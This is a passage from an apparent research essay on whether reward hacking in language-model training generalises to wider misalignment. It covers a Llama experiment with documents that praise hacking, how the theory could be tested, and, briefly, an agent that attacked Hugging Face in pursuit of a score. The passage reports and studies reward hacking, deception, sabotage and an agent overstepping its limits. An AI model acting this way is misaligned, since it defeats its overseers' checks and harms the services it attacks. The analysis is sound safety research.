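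Trying to remove an association was less successful. Another copy of Llama was trained on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Its answers then described hacking favorably, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to hack, all four of its runs, which scored 0.37 to 0.55, were more misaligned than any of the five runs without the documents. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so chance alone would separate the groups completely in this direction about once in 126 tries.

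This result is a problem for judging a model by asking what it thinks of cheating, because the model's stated opinion had changed but the way it generalised from cheating had not improved. Jose and Stastny used one model and one environment, and they acknowledge that a larger or more specific set of documents might have worked.

If association is the right explanation, the amount of wider misalignment should depend on what a model has read and on how its training presents the cheating. That would help explain why the replications disagree. It would also make the theory harder to test unless researchers measure the association before training begins, because they could otherwise explain any result by saying the association must have been strong or weak.

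Nearly all the evidence that reward hacking leads to wider misalignment comes from controlled training experiments. These experiments have shown that reward hacking can produce such misalignment in some models, and that the training context can change the result. Testing whether this holds generally would require training several unrelated models, more than once each, on tasks with flaws they discover for themselves, and comparing each model with copies trained on the same tasks with the flaws fixed. If the models that hacked were no more likely than those copies to deceive or sabotage when they had nothing to gain from it, the general claim would be refuted, although the misalignment in Anthropic's model would still need an explanation.

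The attack on Hugging Face would not count as such a case, because it is much better evidence of how far agents will go for a score than of what they would do if there were no score to pursue.
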